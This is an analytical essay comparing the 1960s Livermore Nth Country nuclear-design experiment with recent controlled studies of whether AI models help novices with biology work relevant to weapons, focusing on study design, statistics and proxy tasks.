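Researchers who study whether AI could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons seem to have made little or no use of LRL's experiment. *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, an article on chatbots, comes closest to citing it, but cites Phillips's student design instead. It argues that language models can do what he did faster and on a larger scale.

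Other writers have come close to citing the experiment. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists already knew the bomb had no essential "secret" that, if well kept, could stop it from spreading. LRL's experiment supports this view, but Panda does not cite it. Bajema and Zarka (2025) also don't mention it in the main text of *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of how AI might affect the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. AI governance researchers often use older nuclear precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945.

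The experiment's value as a precedent therefore depends on its design, and on how that design compares with those of recent AI studies.

### A control group with nothing to compare

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift as the gain from an AI model beyond what people could achieve with other public tools, such as web search and the open literature. Researchers can estimate it by comparing a group that uses AI with one that doesn't. If a share *p₁* of people succeed with AI and a share *p₀* succeed without it, the uplift is the difference *p₁ − p₀* or the ratio *p₁/p₀*.

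LRL had only one team, and its physicists worked from the open literature. Their success is therefore evidence about *p₀*, and they resemble the control group of an uplift study. Their result cannot show how much any additional aid would have helped.

The participants were not a pure control group, though, because LRL let them send written questions to its experts. This was a little like using a chatbot, including the difficulty of working out what to ask. One participant still called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project", according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025). To measure how much the experts' help contributed, LRL would have needed other teams with only a library.

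With one extra team for comparison, LRL still could not have told the effect of its help from the effect of having picked better physicists. In an early AI test by the RAND Corporation, small teams planned hypothetical biological attacks with or without a language model. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* quotes the researchers as saying that differences in people's skills, backgrounds and approaches probably mattered much more than access to the model.

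In 2024 Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift, proposed a more demanding test. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a simple but secure laboratory and perhaps three months, with a large reward for success. They would have to find their own instructions, buy their own equipment and teach themselves the practical skills. Righetti thought that a model that failed easier tests was probably safe, but that one that passed them might still be unable to help a novice in a real laboratory.

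If 80% of the AI group and 75% of the internet group succeeded in Righetti's trial, the uplift would be only five percentage points, but the result would be alarming because three in four novices could make a virus without AI. Restricting AI models would do little to reduce that danger. If instead 10% succeeded with AI and 1% without it, far fewer people would succeed, but AI would account for most of the successes. LRL's experiment could have detected only the first kind of danger, in which public sources are already enough.

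### Three studies with a comparison group

Three recent studies measured both sides of the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) covered work done entirely on computers.

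| Study | Participants | Time | Help beyond public sources | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRL, 1964–1967 | One team of physicists, no comparison group | About three person-years | Experts' written answers, experiments and computing | A credible design on paper, in LRL's own judgement |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Ten laboratory employees, five in each group | About three days per attempt | AI for one group; an expert's hints for anyone stuck | A laboratory product, confirmed by an instrument |
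| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 77 with AI and 76 without | 39 four-hour sessions | AI for one group | Samples that met fixed standards, with assessors unaware of the group |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with or without AI | Up to 13 hours per task | AI for the treatment condition | Correct solutions to biology problems |

At Los Alamos, volunteers who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common procedure with bacteria. One group could use OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, as well as the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper's totals for second attempts do not add up, so they cannot strengthen the result.

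The pilot is more useful for what it showed about running such a test. When the researchers tested an earlier chatbot that could see and speak, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that hardly anyone in the control group should be able to finish a good test task, since otherwise AI has little room to help. They thought their own task was too easy, but this is hard to judge because they helped people who got stuck.

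Hong and colleagues asked participants, mostly undergraduates, to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

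The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. With so few successes, they estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore provides little evidence that AI makes no difference to completing all three tasks.

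AI may have provided a smaller benefit. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

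The researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. A modest benefit is the most likely interpretation, but because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

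Hong and colleagues also gave each novice 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, whereas LRL's physicists needed far more than their planned year. More of the novices might have finished with another few months, and nobody knows whether the gap between the groups would then have widened or closed.

Both studies required keeping forbidden help away from participants. LRL relied on the physicists' consciences and their log of possible leaks. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, staff blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, but four people still admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion. LRL could not have corrected for a serious leak this way, because the leak would have spoiled its only trial.

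The later trial also had clearer standards of success than LRL's experiment, because Hong and colleagues set numerical thresholds. They lowered one threshold after the laboratory work ended, but before they knew who had used AI.

### Why AI helped more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, and those with AI used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to the paper's summary, the people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

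The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, above both the control group (5.1%) and experts without AI (22.2%), although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

These tasks required only an answer, which an AI model could often supply. On most of the tests, the best model alone beat the novices using AI. In the laboratory, people had to turn an answer into physical work and notice when it was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, points out in *Bio hazards* that users who need a model's help won't know when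 its advice is bad. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. If a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent steps in a job, the chance of finishing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If AI raises the chance for each step to 50%, the chance of finishing the job nearly doubles, to 12.5%. With 76 people in each group, that would mean about five successes without AI and nine or ten with it, a gap that could easily be luck. A study that scores hundreds of separate answers can detect an improvement that a study of whole projects would miss.

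In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI helped novices on every set of problems except one, for which the researchers had given every novice the key scientific paper. On that set, the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had helped on the other sets largely by finding the right literature. The evidence is shaky because some participants' instructions for these problems were incomplete, but it fits the experience of the physicists, who took years to find useful publications, and it recalls the bibliography that reviewers cut from LRL's report.

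Earlier tests also produced only written work. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND study and a similar one by OpenAI measured access to information, not the ability to create a biological threat. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Whether that result was statistically significant depended on a correction that critics thought inappropriate.

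### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biosecurity experts expect the need for tacit knowledge to hold novices back, as MacKenzie and Spinardi do for nuclear weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They think much of what such a person needs to succeed can be put into words, so a language model can supply it. They asked three models from 2024 how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

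The laboratory results count against part of this argument. A model that guides a specialist accurately may not give a novice the same guidance, and the novice may not be able to follow it. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had newer models than those Brent and McKelvey tested, but 95% of the participants still did not complete the central tasks.

But another result from the same trial supports Brent and McKelvey. Researchers had expected novices to find cell culture hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI. At least some supposedly tacit skills are therefore easier to learn alone than expected. That makes tacit knowledge a weaker barrier, but it also means AI was not necessary to overcome it.

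The Norwegian case is ambiguous in the same way. The man made his bomb years before chatbots became available, so his success is evidence about what people can do without AI. Like Phillips's design, it is also a single success, with no count of failed attempts.

There seems to be no published trial comparing people with and without AI for chemical weapons. Bajema and Zarka drew on a year of interviews, an expert survey and a workshop, and judged that AI would bring incremental gains, mainly by helping people find information and plan. Would-be weapon makers would still need hands-on skill and large quantities of controlled ingredients, and would still risk poisoning themselves. Existing methods already work for many older chemical weapons, so AI has less to improve.

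These judgements are plausible, but they are forecasts by people who think tacit knowledge is important. Brent and McKelvey use an example from chemistry to dispute its importance. A trial with harmless chemicals could test who is right, as the 2025 trial began to do for biology.

### Why researchers use stand-ins

LRL could ask its physicists to design a real nuclear weapon because weapon design was the laboratory's business and it could keep their work secret. Researchers cannot do the same with biological or chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid member states to develop or produce such weapons and require them to prevent people on their territory from doing so. The treaties allow protective research, but having novices make a real weapon would be very hard to justify as protective.

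Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, harmless work that needs some of the same skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the qualities of a good proxy. The materials must be harmless, and no likely mistake should make them dangerous. They also want the task to resemble what a real attacker would do, but these two aims conflict.

Hong and colleagues' proxy left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. Someone who passed every task might still have been unable to complete a real project. LRL had likewise left out fabrication and the supply of plutonium.

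Leaving out the problem of getting materials matters less in biology than for nuclear weapons, where fissile material is the main barrier. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that biological threats start from things that occur in nature and that people can multiply with common equipment, which makes skill one of the main barriers. A biology trial that supplies the materials therefore still tests much of what stops a novice.

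Proxy tasks also let researchers publish their methods and results in detail, while most of LRL's evaluation is still secret. Tests of AI's nuclear weapons capabilities still face the old secrecy restrictions. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested successive versions of Anthropic's Claude on a Top Secret computer system. Anyone who repeated LRL's experiment with a chatbot in the United States would probably have to work in similar secrecy, because the resulting design would again be Restricted Data.

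### Newer models and better-trained users

All three studies are now out of date as measurements of AI. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Models have improved greatly since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. In September 2026 the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. No comparable trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models.

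AI companies have had to make decisions before such trials were available. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that people performed 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons when they used Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic tightened its safeguards as a precaution, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education. That is a lower standard of proof than showing uplift, and it is sensible when a trial takes months and a mistake could kill many people.

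Anthropic has since tested people with much more training. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level experts plan complex virology experiments much faster and better than similar experts with only the internet. But every plan contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. Like LRL's experiment, this test ended with work on paper, so the experts could not discover their mistakes in the lab.

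Researchers disagree about which users matter most. In the discussion of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one commenter supposed that one person in a million wants to kill millions of people. At that rate, the United States would have about 300 such people among its 300 million people, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs. The reply was that experts will probably reach dangerous abilities first, so testing them gives earlier warning. The two arguments are compatible because the first concerns how many people might try and the second concerns how soon someone might succeed.

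LRL's physicists, who were new to weapons but well trained in research, fit neither group. The closest equivalent today would be a trial in which capable scientists from other fields work in a biology laboratory for a year or more, some with AI and some without. Nobody appears to have published one.
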